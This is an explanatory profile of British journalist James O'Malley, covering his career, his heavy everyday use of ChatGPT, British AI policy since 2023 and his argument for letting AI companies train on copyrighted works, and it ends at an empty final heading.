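# James O'Malley on AI, British technology policy and AI copyright

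## James O'Malley's career, newsletter and political outlook

James O'Malley is a British freelance journalist who writes about technology, politics and, often, trains. His main outlet is *Odds and Ends of History*, a Substack newsletter, and he co-hosts a weekly podcast about why it is so hard to build things in Britain. He is enthusiastic about artificial intelligence. In *How AI has made my life better*, he calls himself an outlier in his profession and social circle for his "naive AI boosterism". He relies on OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for much of his working day. Although he earns his living by writing, he has also argued that AI companies should be allowed to train their systems on copyrighted work.

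### From Gizmodo UK to Substack

In a post for subscribers, O'Malley recalls that early in his career he churned out articles to attract search traffic, on subjects like the ten best iPhone cases of 2013, for £40 each. He later edited Gizmodo UK, the British edition of the American technology site. Live Science and Inverse's *James O'Malley* page both confirm that he held the job, but neither says when. Live Science also lists a master's degree in international relations and the job title "data wrangler".

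His best-known story from the Gizmodo period came out in 2017. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's public transport, had found in a test that it could follow passengers around the Underground by picking up wifi signals from their phones, even when a phone had not joined the station's network. O'Malley obtained the findings before TfL published them. In *Crowdsourcing in the London Underground with Wifi Data* (2017), a researcher who had earlier studied Tube journeys with the same kind of data welcomed O'Malley's article and confirmed that it drew on a Freedom of Information request. TfL published its own report that September. Gizmodo's write-up of the report opens with a reminder of the earlier scoop. The original site is now offline, but the write-up survives as London Reconnections' *Underground Wifi Tracking*.

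As a freelance he has written for The Spectator, Wired, The Telegraph, the New Statesman, Politico's European edition and The House, a magazine about Parliament. For Inverse he mostly covered rockets. Two older pieces are relevant to his later views about AI. In March 2019 TechRadar published his opinion piece against the European Union's Copyright Directive, in which he argued that the new rules would make the biggest technology companies harder to beat. He wrote it more than three years before ChatGPT existed, so his suspicion of strict copyright rules did not come from liking chatbots. The Spectator's *James O'Malley* page lists a similar piece on why governments cannot simply break up Big Tech.

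Meanwhile, freelancing was becoming a harder way to make a living, as budgets shrank and editors moved on or stopped replying. O'Malley had a regular technology column in the British edition of Reader's Digest until the money ran out, leaving his last two invoices unpaid. He had also ghost-written copy for company websites, the kind of corporate work that journalists in this position usually turn to. Around September 2023, he introduced paid subscriptions for the newsletter, and more than a hundred people signed up in the first week or so.

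A year later the newsletter paid for about two days of his working week. The difficulty is churn, the rate at which subscribers cancel. A provocative post, such as one attacking the campaigning group Good Law Project, brings in a batch of new paying subscribers, about half of whom stay for the long term. He loses a few more when he goes a week without posting. But income from many small payments rarely disappears all at once, whereas income that depends on a commissioning editor can.

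O'Malley expects AI to destroy nearly all "lower tier" writing, including the corporate copy he used to fall back on. He thinks writing that people buy because a particular person wrote it will survive. He counts his authenticity as a human among the main things his subscribers pay for, and he advertises the newsletter as "human-written". His living therefore depends on people continuing to pay for human writing, a stake he has declared, but this doesn't bias his opinions in one obvious direction. He already had a mailing list and loyal readers when he made the prediction, so he can lose £40 articles to a chatbot and carry on, unlike writers who still live on them.

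### Essays, links, document requests and code

The newsletter's core is a long essay, published roughly once a week and usually 2,000 to 3,000 words. Each essay argues a single thesis, which O'Malley says he needs to work out before he starts typing. Sometimes he spends two days on a piece, loses faith in the idea and throws it away. He aims for what he bills as mildly contrarian takes. For instance, he has argued that the British government should buy Twitter.

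Between essays, O'Malley publishes round-ups of links with short comments. He stopped for a while because each one took a working day, but later resumed. They come out about once a fortnight: number 76 appeared in late August 2025 and number 88, O'Malley's *Bikes and battle cruisers (Odds and Ends #88)* (2026), in late February. Number 88 covered an AI breakthrough, electric car chargers, Chinese solar and wind farms, and changes in the code that styles web pages. AI is one of his many interests, and none of the dozen most recent headlines on the newsletter's front page in September 2025, preserved in a mirror of O'Malley's *Odds and Ends of History*, mentions it.

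O'Malley used the Freedom of Information Act to get the privacy assessment and contract paperwork for Project EDMOND, a Transport for London model of how Londoners move about. The Act gives anyone the right to ask a public body for information it holds, and the body must supply it unless an exemption applies. In *It's crazy how much Transport for London can learn about us*, his post on phone tracking, he wrote "I'm not really a scoop-getting journalist" before describing the documents he had just obtained.

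EDMOND starts from location records that TfL licenses from the mobile network O2. In 2023 these covered up to 40 ordinary weekdays and as many as 25 million phones. O2 infers where customers live from where their phones are overnight, and where they work from where the phones are during office hours. It gives TfL totals for small districts, with no individual records. According to an earlier TfL report, the system drops any area with fewer than ten phones. TfL scales the totals up to the whole population over the age of 12. It also estimates whether people went by car, bus or bicycle, partly from the quality of public transport at each point along the route. When TfL checked those estimates against its traditional household survey, they matched.

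O'Malley told readers that there was no scandal and that he was impressed, but he was also uneasy. He tests a new technology by imagining it in the hands of a bad actor, and phone networks that keep a month of everybody's movements do badly on that test. He admitted that he did not know where the balance lay. His one firm conclusion was that Britain should build institutions strong enough to let people use such technology safely, rather than give it up. That leaves a hard problem for later, because the data will still be there if the institutions weaken.

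O'Malley is also a hobbyist programmer. He works in PHP, an old and unfashionable language for building websites, and by his own account has only limited knowledge of programming. He makes small scripts to crunch data or pull it from other services, and ChatGPT now writes most of the code. His experience of AI may not fully carry over to other people, because he can tell a chatbot exactly what is wrong with its code and many users can't.

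### Abundance politics

O'Malley's politics are easiest to see in the podcast he presents with Martin Robbins. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast YIMBY Pod* dates the first episode to 10 March 2025. The show began as The Abundance Agenda, still had that name in late 2025, and had become YIMBY Pod by the end of February 2026. YIMBY stands for "yes in my back yard", a reply to the NIMBYs who accept new building in principle but oppose it near their own homes.

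Abundance politics is the view that governments should make it easier to build homes, energy, transport and technology. Its supporters think rich countries are short of these things mainly because so many people and bodies can delay a project or add conditions to it, which makes permission slow and expensive to get. They think money and engineering skill matter less. They want to reduce the number of vetoes, which they expect to lead to lower prices and faster growth. The first episode was about the slow progress of big British projects such as HS2, the high-speed railway from London to Birmingham.

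Nuclear power illustrates this outlook. In late 2025 O'Malley and Robbins went through the findings of a government review of the nuclear industry, looking for ways to build reactors more quickly and cheaply. In the same episode they interviewed Claire Coutinho, the Conservative shadow energy secretary, about cheap energy and her wish to abolish the Climate Change Act. Reactors produce very little carbon, so someone who worries about the climate and someone who wants to scrap Britain's main climate law can both want more of them. Part of the appeal of abundance as a political programme is that it lets people cooperate on building things while they disagree about why.

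O'Malley's abundance politics provokes opposition over planning. In February 2026 he published an essay calling for the abolition of Natural England, the public body that advises on wildlife and landscape and that planners must consult about many developments. He noted cheerfully that it had annoyed people on Bluesky, a social network. Their objections have some force, because a veto over building sometimes protects something irreplaceable, such as a rare habitat, and a count of homes built doesn't include the benefit of keeping it. The case for abundance politics is strongest where a rule imposes a heavy burden and protects little, but that has to be argued for each rule.

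O'Malley does not back every proposal that promises people more of something. Within ten days in 2025, he set out a way to pay for extending the Bakerloo Line, one of London's Underground routes, and dismissed a campaign to make the capital's transport free as "basically unworkable". Both positions fit an outlook concerned with how much a country can supply, since free fares would not in themselves add trains. He applies the same thinking to information in his campaign to make Britain's address data free to use. His party politics are harder to place. He offers advice to Labour ministers, is sympathetic to Conservatives when they want to build, and writes scathingly about Reform UK, the right-wing populist party.

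### What a large language model is

When O'Malley defends AI, he usually means large language models (LLMs), the type of system behind ChatGPT and its rivals. An LLM is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and produces a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. To write an answer, the computer picks a likely word or fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete.

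Training sets the values of those numbers. A developer gathers an enormous amount of text, including books, news articles and web pages. The training software gives the model the start of a passage and compares its prediction with the actual next word. Suppose the passage starts "the train to Brighton was", the next word is "late", and the model gave "late" a probability of 5%. The software calculates how to adjust each number to make "late" slightly more probable, makes the adjustments and moves on to another prediction. The usual measure of error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right word, so a probability of 5% gives an error of about 3.0 and 50% gives about 0.7. Each adjustment changes almost nothing, but after trillions of words the model has learned grammar, many facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because these all help it predict text. Developers then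 train it further on examples and ratings of good answers so that it works as an assistant.

The same principle works for pictures. *Test tube*, O'Malley's report for The House on AI cameras in Underground stations, explains that engineers now show a statistical model thousands of photographs of an object instead of trying to describe it in code. The model then uses probabilities to recognise the object.

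Developers have to copy works to train an LLM on them, and the copyright dispute is about that copying. The finished model does not keep the works on file as a library does, although it can sometimes reproduce passages, especially ones that appeared often in the training text. It also does not look facts up unless its makers connect it to a search engine. It produces probable text, so it can state a falsehood confidently, an error called hallucination.

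O'Malley strongly emphasises the difference between "instant" models, which answer straight away, and "reasoning" models, which take longer. He describes reasoning models as looping their responses back through the model a few times, like a writer rereading a paragraph before sending it. That description is fair for a general reader but a little loose, because every LLM feeds its own words back in as it writes. Developers train reasoning models to use this ability to write out intermediate steps, try approaches and check them before answering.

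### British AI policy since 2023

O'Malley's arguments about AI are mostly addressed to British governments, and there have been three since 2023. Rishi Sunak's Conservatives inherited a "pro-innovation" policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that this policy left existing regulators to deal with AI at the point of use and did not regulate the technology itself. ChatGPT weakened confidence in that approach. In 2023 Sunak created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), first under Michelle Donelan, set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor the risks and hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. Labour took office under Keir Starmer in July 2024 with a promise to regulate the most advanced models, but soon gave priority to growth. In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations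 by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and a month later the Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle was technology secretary until September 2025, and Liz Kendall followed. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. Kendall left the government, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, reports that Narayan, until then a junior minister, would now attend cabinet. Since then the government has again put more emphasis on safety. On 30 November, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems. In the transcript that Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he reads from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warns that AI companies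 are using AI to build their next models. A dedicated AI law is not expected soon. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want common international standards first, and hope to get them while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

The end of DSIT also split up the parts of government that O'Malley writes about. According to Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, the AI incubator, which builds tools for public services, moved to the culture department. AI adoption went to the business department, and the AI Security Institute to a new unit around the prime minister. Ball worries that nobody may end up in charge of a policy divided among so many departments. Burnham also cancelled the government's digital identity scheme. O'Malley had argued in The House that the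 building blocks for it were already in place. In February 2026, five months before DSIT closed, O'Malley urged his readers to answer its survey on opening up public data and press for free address data.

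## Everyday use of AI, and how large and dangerous O'Malley thinks it is

In December 2025 O'Malley saw a Bluesky post by Molly Jong-Fast, an American political commentator, and took it to mean that she saw no value in AI. Both of them sell their opinions and spend the day at a keyboard, yet O'Malley was using ChatGPT almost constantly. In his reply, *How AI has made my life better*, he argues that it is now almost impossible to use AI tools without improving your life.

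O'Malley's main comparison is between AI and a washing machine. If a washing machine appeared in your house, you would be better off, even if the people who ran the industry were insufferable and had far too much political power. He concedes that the investment in AI may be unsustainable and that the "Tech Bros" may be malevolent, but thinks neither point shows whether the product works. That is a good reply to anyone who concludes that ChatGPT must be useless because they dislike the people selling it. The comparison is weaker on reliability. A chatbot's mistakes are harder to notice than a washing machine's dirty clothes, because a false answer looks exactly like a true one. A chatbot's usefulness therefore depends on how good the user is at noticing mistakes, and much of the disagreement between O'Malley and his readers is about this.

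He also points to ChatGPT's popularity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had 800 million weekly users, though O'Malley acknowledges that this might include people who use OpenAI's models through other software, such as Siri. So many people coming back suggests that they get something out of it, but doesn't show that the answers were right.

### What he uses ChatGPT for

O'Malley has largely replaced Google with ChatGPT. When he wondered how manufacturers test a new airliner with people on board, and whether the crew take parachutes, ChatGPT wrote an answer to his specific question and he could ask follow-ups. With a search engine, he would have had to piece the answer together from several pages. On a phone he often prefers ChatGPT to the web altogether. This scares him because he makes his living from content, and readers who get their answers from a chatbot have little reason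 to visit the site that published the information.

The serious uses grew during 2025, after OpenAI released its reasoning models o1 and o3. Before a podcast interview he has ChatGPT write a briefing on the guest's views about housing, energy and so on, which Wikipedia often doesn't cover. An article such as his essay on the Sunday trading laws, which limit the opening hours of large shops, goes through roughly these steps:

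1. He asks for a "deep research" report, for which ChatGPT searches the web and writes a long summary with references. For Sunday trading, he wanted the history of attempts to change the law.
2. He opens the reference for any claim he plans to use, judges whether the source is credible and checks that it supports the summary.
3. He writes the piece himself.
4. He pastes the text back in with the instruction "Factcheck this". The model picks out the factual claims and compares them with what it can find online.
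5. He asks for a list of corrections to spelling, grammar, missing words and flow, and forbids comments on tone. Earlier models used to tell him to take out the jokes.

The research report is riskier than the fact-check. If the report contains a fabrication and O'Malley doesn't check it, the fabrication goes into his essay. The fact-check covers existing text, so a mistake the model misses leaves the essay no worse, although O'Malley may then trust it too much. A cautious newcomer would do well to start with the fact-check. But the same system does both jobs, and a falsehood it took from a bad web page in step 1 could easily pass in step 4. O'Malley's safeguard is to click on the references. He is sure that the routine reduces his errors, though he gives no count.

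Mistakes matter less on holiday. In Mexico City, O'Malley asked for suggestions suited to his interests and got political history and the rapid bus system instead of nightclubs. Before the trip, he had asked ChatGPT to watch for tickets to lucha libre, Mexican wrestling, and a couple of weeks later it emailed him that they were on sale. He photographed a small protest blocking a street and learned that indigenous street vendors were angry about their treatment by the state. He doesn't mention checking this, which hardly matters for a passer-by, though a reporter covering the protest would have to. A reader who tried ChatGPT for restaurants found that most of its suggestions had recently closed. Another comment recommended adding "look it up" to a question so that the model searches the web instead of relying on its training data, which may be long out of date.

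O'Malley most loves trying out odd ideas on ChatGPT. He asked it how order could survive if anyone could build a Hiroshima-sized bomb for £1,000. The conversation turned to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some technologies could be so destructive and so easy to make that only extreme policing would save civilisation. ChatGPT proposed constant surveillance, a record of who had handled every component, and collective punishment of whole districts so that neighbours would police each other. O'Malley offers this as an answer to people who think AI can't be creative. It seems better evidence that the model can draw on a wide range of existing writing, since Bostrom had already explored the problem, and O'Malley doesn't go to ChatGPT for particularly novel ideas.

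O'Malley's use of AI has changed most in coding. In December he was still asking ChatGPT for scripts and for single commands, such as one that joins the week's podcast audio to a still picture for YouTube. By February he had moved on to Codex, OpenAI's coding app, as he recounts in *How I've used AI to improve my work* (O'Malley, 2026). The user points Codex at a folder and the model writes and changes the files itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot leaves the user to copy the code out of the conversation and run it. O'Malley quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought AI coding had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" around December 2025. O'Malley could hardly believe that within a couple of weeks he had built a set of tools that he now uses regularly in his work and life.

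O'Malley's regular use of a personal tool is decent evidence that it works, because he can see whether it does its job, and if it breaks, only he is affected. Regular use is weaker evidence for a script that processes data, because the script can run without an error message and still drop a tenth of the rows. To catch that, he needs some idea of what the answer should look like.

### Why other people find AI useless

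O'Malley suspects that a new digital divide is opening between people who use AI and people who don't. The phrase originally described the gap between people who used computers and those who, like his grandparents, didn't. That gap still exists. The Good Things Foundation, a charity, estimates that about 1.5 million people have no smartphone, tablet or laptop, and Lloyds estimates that 7.9 million lack basic digital skills, such as spotting a scam email.

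The idea of a divide fits some non-users better than others. Jong-Fast has a computer and knows how to use it. If she tried ChatGPT and disliked it, calling that a "divide" makes her choice sound like a handicap. But many people have never seen what a chatbot is for. O'Malley noted in February that the apps open with an empty box and no hint of what they can do, and that after his December essay several people wrote to say his examples had shown them what AI could do. One reader explained that a newcomer may try something the system happens to be bad at and take the failure as strong evidence against the whole technology.

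O'Malley has two explanations for why his results are so much better than other people's. One is that they use the wrong model. He almost always used GPT-5.1 Thinking, a reasoning model, while the AI answers at the top of a Google search come from an instant one. He had a small demonstration at home. When his partner was struggling to fit a door handle, he tried ChatGPT's voice and video mode, which ran on the instant model, and it kept repeating the same useless suggestions. (The solution was a large mallet, which a reasoning model might not have thought of either.)

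O'Malley's divide has better support than the door handle example. Soon after GPT-5 came out, Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about LLMs, passed on the business professor Ethan Mollick's complaint that a user who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that the model could even change within a conversation. On one set of benchmarks, GPT-5 ranked first at its high setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its minimal setting. The blogger Zvi likewise argued in *GPT-5* that people underrated the model because they judged plain GPT-5 instead of the Thinking version. Mollick added that users could get the good model reliably only if they paid and knew which one to pick, so money may explain part of O'Malley's divide.

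His other explanation is that he asks different things and treats the answers differently. He accepts a list of sights in Tokyo or an account of photosynthesis as given, but if he is going to publish something, he reads the answer sceptically and follows the references. One reader doubted that this saves any time, since combing through an unfamiliar text for hidden errors must take as long as doing the research, and people who do their own research at least know where they cut corners. The objection only partly applies to O'Malley's routine, because if a briefing makes forty claims and he uses six, he has only six to check. But checking those six won't show him what the briefing left out. The same reader made a related point about the facts that turn up by chance during a search and sometimes change the question. An answer that fits the question perfectly contains fewer of them.

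O'Malley says he now rarely encounters hallucinations. Given measurements from late 2026, his experience is believable but a poor guide to AI models in general. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. A few weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

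Those figures cover only questions a model can't answer correctly, so they aren't error rates for ordinary use. Suppose a model can correctly answer 95 of your 100 questions. If it guesses on 59% of the other five, you get about three false answers in a hundred, and at 4% you get fewer than one. Someone asking about photosynthesis will hardly ever notice a problem, but a model is more likely to guess about an obscure planning dispute because it is less likely to have the answer. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were running at maximum effort, so choosing a model that reasons for longer is not enough to prevent guessing.

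In the essay O'Malley also listed things he doesn't ask for, including complicated, precise mathematical proofs, and noted that an LLM could summarise a long government report and still miscount the letters in "strawberry". In November 2026, however, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI covered it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Journalism has no equivalent check, because no program can certify that a minister meant what is claimed in a briefing, so O'Malley will probably have to keep checking references for some time.

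Neither of O'Malley's explanations covers people who don't enjoy using AI. One reader found talking to a chatbot unpleasant and preferred working out ideas on the page or with colleagues. The reader compared this to sport, where children who enjoy it practise and improve, while those who don't never reach the point where it becomes rewarding. The same reader had strong ethical objections about copyright and sustainability. A better model would not resolve either complaint. A professional programmer reported that AI was handy for quick scripts but seldom gave the right answer in very specialised work. That was before Codex impressed O'Malley, but his own coding is mostly the kind of work AI could do earliest.

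### How big a deal he thinks it is

O'Malley thinks AI is here to stay, whatever happens to particular AI companies, because people have invented something useful and won't give it up. He had made a related argument in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model that alarmed investors in American technology. In *DeepSeek isn't a victory for the AI sceptics*, which the link site Bored Reading lists among his newsletters, he compared cheaper AI with cheaper computer chips, which people began putting in lightbulbs and doorbells as prices fell. Similarly, he expected developers to use whatever computing power they saved to make models smarter. Greater efficiency might hurt chipmakers' shareholders for a while without making AI less important.

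The washing machine comparison doesn't fully fit ChatGPT. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, you still have the machine, but ChatGPT runs on computers that its users don't own. The argument still works because some developers let anyone download their models. In November 2026 Willison was running one of them, the Chinese model Qwen 3.8, on a laptop, and that copy would survive its developer's bankruptcy. So O'Malley is very likely right that nobody can un-invent LLMs, but that doesn't settle how good the surviving models would be, what they would cost or what rules governments would set for them. Governments heavily restrict nuclear weapons, for example, even though those can't be un-invented either.

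O'Malley's podcast co-host, Martin Robbins, is sceptical about AI. According to MyPodcastData, they spent a whole episode debating it in August 2025, after the launch of GPT-5. Robbins argued that the hype was out of control, while O'Malley, in the role of "wide-eyed optimist", argued that LLMs might be a significant technology after all. The following week's episode notes link to a piece by O'Malley on why he still thinks AI will "eat the world". The two argued about it again in February 2026, over a study that cast doubt on whether AI would raise productivity much.

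"Significant" is a weaker claim than "eat the world". In the discussion under the December essay, one commenter thought AI was most likely important "on the scale of the internet, not the wheel", and expected to count as a sceptic in Silicon Valley. That is a low estimate by the standards of late 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The researcher Ege Erdil expects much slower progress. He gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. But even full automation in 2040 would be a far bigger change than the internet, which changed most jobs but left people doing them. O'Malley's case for using ChatGPT doesn't depend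 on these forecasts, because a tool can be worth having, as a washing machine is, whether or not it transforms the economy.

### Catastrophic risk and regulation

One reader replied to the December essay that many of the best minds in AI expect it to kill everyone, adding, "But yes it makes your holidays better." The criticism is fair, because O'Malley wrote about what AI does for him and set aside its effects on society. He did recognise the question. His most generous reading of Jong-Fast's post was that she had weighed the possible harm to society against the usefulness of the tools and decided that the harm was greater. He didn't argue that such a judgement would be wrong.

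O'Malley does not appear to have discussed catastrophic risk, AI safety law, frontier models or the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful online content, at length. None of the fifty podcast entries that MyPodcastData describes, which run to late February 2026, mentions these as a topic. He may think the danger is small, or he may think it is serious and leave it to other writers, but the lack of coverage is not evidence for either.

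O'Malley has also written about AI growth zones, where the government wants to speed up the building of data centres. In April 2025 he and Robbins interviewed Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI researcher, about whether AI systems could have interests that people ought to take into account. Her new non-profit, Eleos Research, focuses on this question, known as AI welfare.

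## The case for letting AI companies train on copyrighted works, and the replies

In Britain, anyone who copies a substantial part of a copyrighted work needs the copyright owner's permission unless an exception applies. Developers copy works in bulk to train AI models, which policymakers call text and data mining (TDM). The Intellectual Property Office's official guide, *Exceptions to copyright* (2014), lists an exception for TDM in non-commercial research. The consultancy Public First explains that it covers only people who already have lawful access to the material. A university linguist can therefore run software over ten thousand newspaper articles from the library's subscription. OpenAI can't do the same in Britain to build a product without a licence or a legal argument that no British court has yet accepted.

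### Five years without a decision

British governments have been trying to settle the question since 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The Conservatives proposed an exception for commercial text and data mining in 2022 and dropped it in 2023, after the creative industries objected. Labour tried again with a consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. Of its four options, ministers preferred an exception that rights-holders could opt out of, with transparency rules for developers. The others were leaving the law unchanged, requiring a licence in every case, and creating a broad exception.

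Musicians and writers hated the government's plans. As the consultation closed, more than a thousand musicians released an album of near-silent recordings of empty studios. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. lawmakers back artists' protest against government plans* that politicians were taking their side. That November Paul McCartney joined in with a near-silent recording lasting two minutes and 45 seconds, according to a Guardian story that the blogger Currier reposted.

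According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials received 11,520 responses, and most rejected the opt-out. Many respondents used template letters, so the total reflects how well the creative industries organised more than what the public thought. But some people in AI and research also disliked the plan, because they considered it stricter than the rules abroad.

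Meanwhile, peers in the House of Lords, led by the film-maker Beeban Kidron, repeatedly voted to amend a data bill to make AI companies disclose the works they train on. The Commons kept removing the clause, and the bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 without it. Fairhurst (2026) recounts in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* that ministers accepted a duty to report on copyright and AI as a compromise. They also had to assess the economic effects of their options.

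Ministers published both documents on 18 March 2026. They no longer preferred the opt-out but had not chosen an alternative. They wanted more evidence and promised not to reform copyright law until they were confident that a reform would work. In a *Q&A* (2026), lawyers at the firm Proskauer called this position a gift to creators and a problem for AI, because without a new exception AI companies still need permission.

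That is still the position. In August the government told petitioners that it was reviewing how creators can control their work online and what developers should disclose. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, asked in the committee's letter of 13 October, *AI and copyright* (2026), which minister was now responsible for the subject. She also asked when the government would start a consultation on digital copies of people's faces and voices, which it had planned for the summer.

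### O'Malley's argument

In *Britain seems to have taken the worst possible position*, an essay from April 2026, O'Malley compares the dispute over AI training to the problem of the Irish border after Brexit. Once Britain left the European Union's single market, a customs and regulatory border had to run either across the island of Ireland or down the Irish Sea. Both options were unpleasant, and years of ingenious proposals failed to produce a third. He thinks the government faces a similar choice between letting developers train AI on copyrighted works and forbidding it. He would allow it, though he expects either decision to make a lot of people furious.

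He begins by supposing that rights-holders get what they want, and Britain bans or heavily restricts training. Copyright treaties, starting with the Berne Convention of 1886, commit about 180 countries to protecting each other's authors, but no similar agreement covers training. Japan, Singapore and the United States all allow it under various conditions. A British novel on sale in Tokyo or New York can therefore end up in a model trained there, whatever the law is in Britain.

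O'Malley thinks it is a fantasy that Britain could close the gap by negotiating a treaty. The United States and China are competing to lead in AI, and even if both agreed to restrict training, other countries could attract investment by staying out. History mostly supports him. For much of the nineteenth century, American publishers reprinted British novels without paying, and the United States joined the Berne Convention only in 1989. Britain might eventually get a treaty, but probably too late to help anyone writing now.

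Next he imagines a force field around British studios that keeps their work out of every AI model. AI would still transform Britain's creative industries, he argues, because they sell to the whole world, and AI is changing what the world watches and how people make it. A model trained without any British songs can still produce cheap music that competes with them.

He also argues that restricting training will lead developers to build elsewhere. His example is Anthropic, which ministers and London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, were then trying to persuade to move its headquarters to London. He rejects compulsory licensing partly because paying royalties would require someone to work out which works lay behind each answer. He suggests that a friend asked about the First World War would draw on a mixture of books, school lessons, *Blackadder* and pub conversations that they could never itemise. He also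 quotes the government's impact assessment, in which officials warned that licensing could slow AI adoption and growth across the economy, including in the creative industries.

O'Malley doesn't like this conclusion. He accepts that creators may feel violated, and he acknowledges that he has a personal interest in people continuing to pay for human writing. But he thinks nobody can un-invent generative AI, so he would rather Britain shared in the growth and used some of the proceeds to subsidise the arts. He also expects audiences to pay extra for a connection with a human artist, as they already do on YouTube and at concerts, even when AI can make Hollywood-quality pictures for almost nothing.

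That is a good bet for O'Malley or Paul McCartney, but a worse one for session musicians, translators and packaging illustrators, whose audiences rarely know their names. A subsidy might help them, but a future chancellor could cut it, whereas they would be legally entitled to a licence fee.

### Consent, payment and disclosure

Most of the creators' campaign isn't an attempt to stop AI. In *Protect creators' rights*, a parliamentary petition that more than 10,000 people signed, Phelan called for developers to disclose the works they train on in enough detail for creators to recognise their own. Creators could then enforce their rights, negotiate licences and get paid. They need this disclosure because an author can't refuse permission, or charge for it, without knowing that a company has used their book.

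Many creators told the government that an opt-out would be impractical. An author can put a machine-readable refusal on a personal website, for example, but has no control over a fan site or pirate library that carries the same text. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *AI, copyright and the UK's creative industries* (2025) warned that the plan would particularly harm people at the start of their careers, who are also the least likely to have a lawyer or agent to protect their interests.

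Creators also deny that the law needs clarifying, and the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee agreed with them in *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026). According to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026), the committee attributed the problem to widespread unlicensed use and a lack of transparency rather than an outdated law. It urged ministers to rule out a copyright exception with an opt-out and take a "licensing-first" approach, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026) calls it.

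O'Malley, on the other hand, thinks Britain has no settled rules. Microsoft's *Written evidence (AIC0012)* likewise complained that businesses have no clear assurance that they may analyse material they can lawfully read. The creators seem to be right about the wording of the statute, since an exception for non-commercial research fairly plainly leaves out commercial training. The uncertainty exists because no court has decided the question, and some of the companies asking for clarity would be very unhappy with a clear rule against training.

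The companies have a better complaint about which uses need a licence. Times Higher Education's *Copyright maximalism will stifle a research-intensive digital economy* points out that a British business may need a further licence to extract facts from articles it already pays to read, even though copyright doesn't protect facts. That is a good argument for letting a drug company search medical journals, but a weaker one for training a system that can write a competing article.

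### Whether Britain can set terms for models trained abroad

O'Malley's strongest point is about where training happens, and Britain's main court case on AI training supports it. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any of it had happened in Britain. So, as the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) explains, the court never decided whether training without a licence infringes copyright.

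Getty also argued that Stability had broken the law against importing or dealing in infringing copies, which applies wherever the copies were made. The usual example is a crate of pirated books, but Stability had let people in Britain download its finished model. In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an AI model can count as an "article" even though it is intangible, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Copyright and AI*. But she ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because the model consists of numbers derived from training and has never contained Getty's pictures. DWF's *The first major UK ruling on generative AI and IP rights* (2025) records that Getty succeeded only on trade marks, and only in part.

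If that ruling had gone the other way, according to Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025), any generative AI trained on unlicensed works might have become infringing when someone downloaded it in Britain. Getty took the question to the Court of Appeal in 2026, but Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* cautions against expecting a complete answer. Getty had abandoned its training claim, so the appeal won't test whether training in Britain is lawful. Even a win for Getty might not affect ChatGPT, because its users don't download the model but send questions to a computer that may be in another country.

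Parliament could go further than the courts, though, by attaching conditions to the sale of AI products, as the European Union already does. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and must publish a summary of its training material. The preamble extends the copyright duty to models trained anywhere. Britain could similarly require disclosure or payment as a condition of selling to British customers, just as it makes foreign carmakers meet British safety standards. With that option, the choice is less binary than the one over the Irish border.

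Britain has less leverage over AI developers than the EU, which has about 450 million people to Britain's fewer than 70 million, so a developer facing strict British terms might release its models there late or not at all. Few companies would leave Britain over a disclosure rule, but some might if they had to license every work in a training set of trillions of words. The government has noted calls to apply British copyright law to models trained overseas, but for now it proposes only to monitor what happens elsewhere. O'Malley is probably right that a ban on training in Britain would protect almost nobody, but he doesn't really answer the creators who would settle for disclosure and a fee.

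### How permissive American law is

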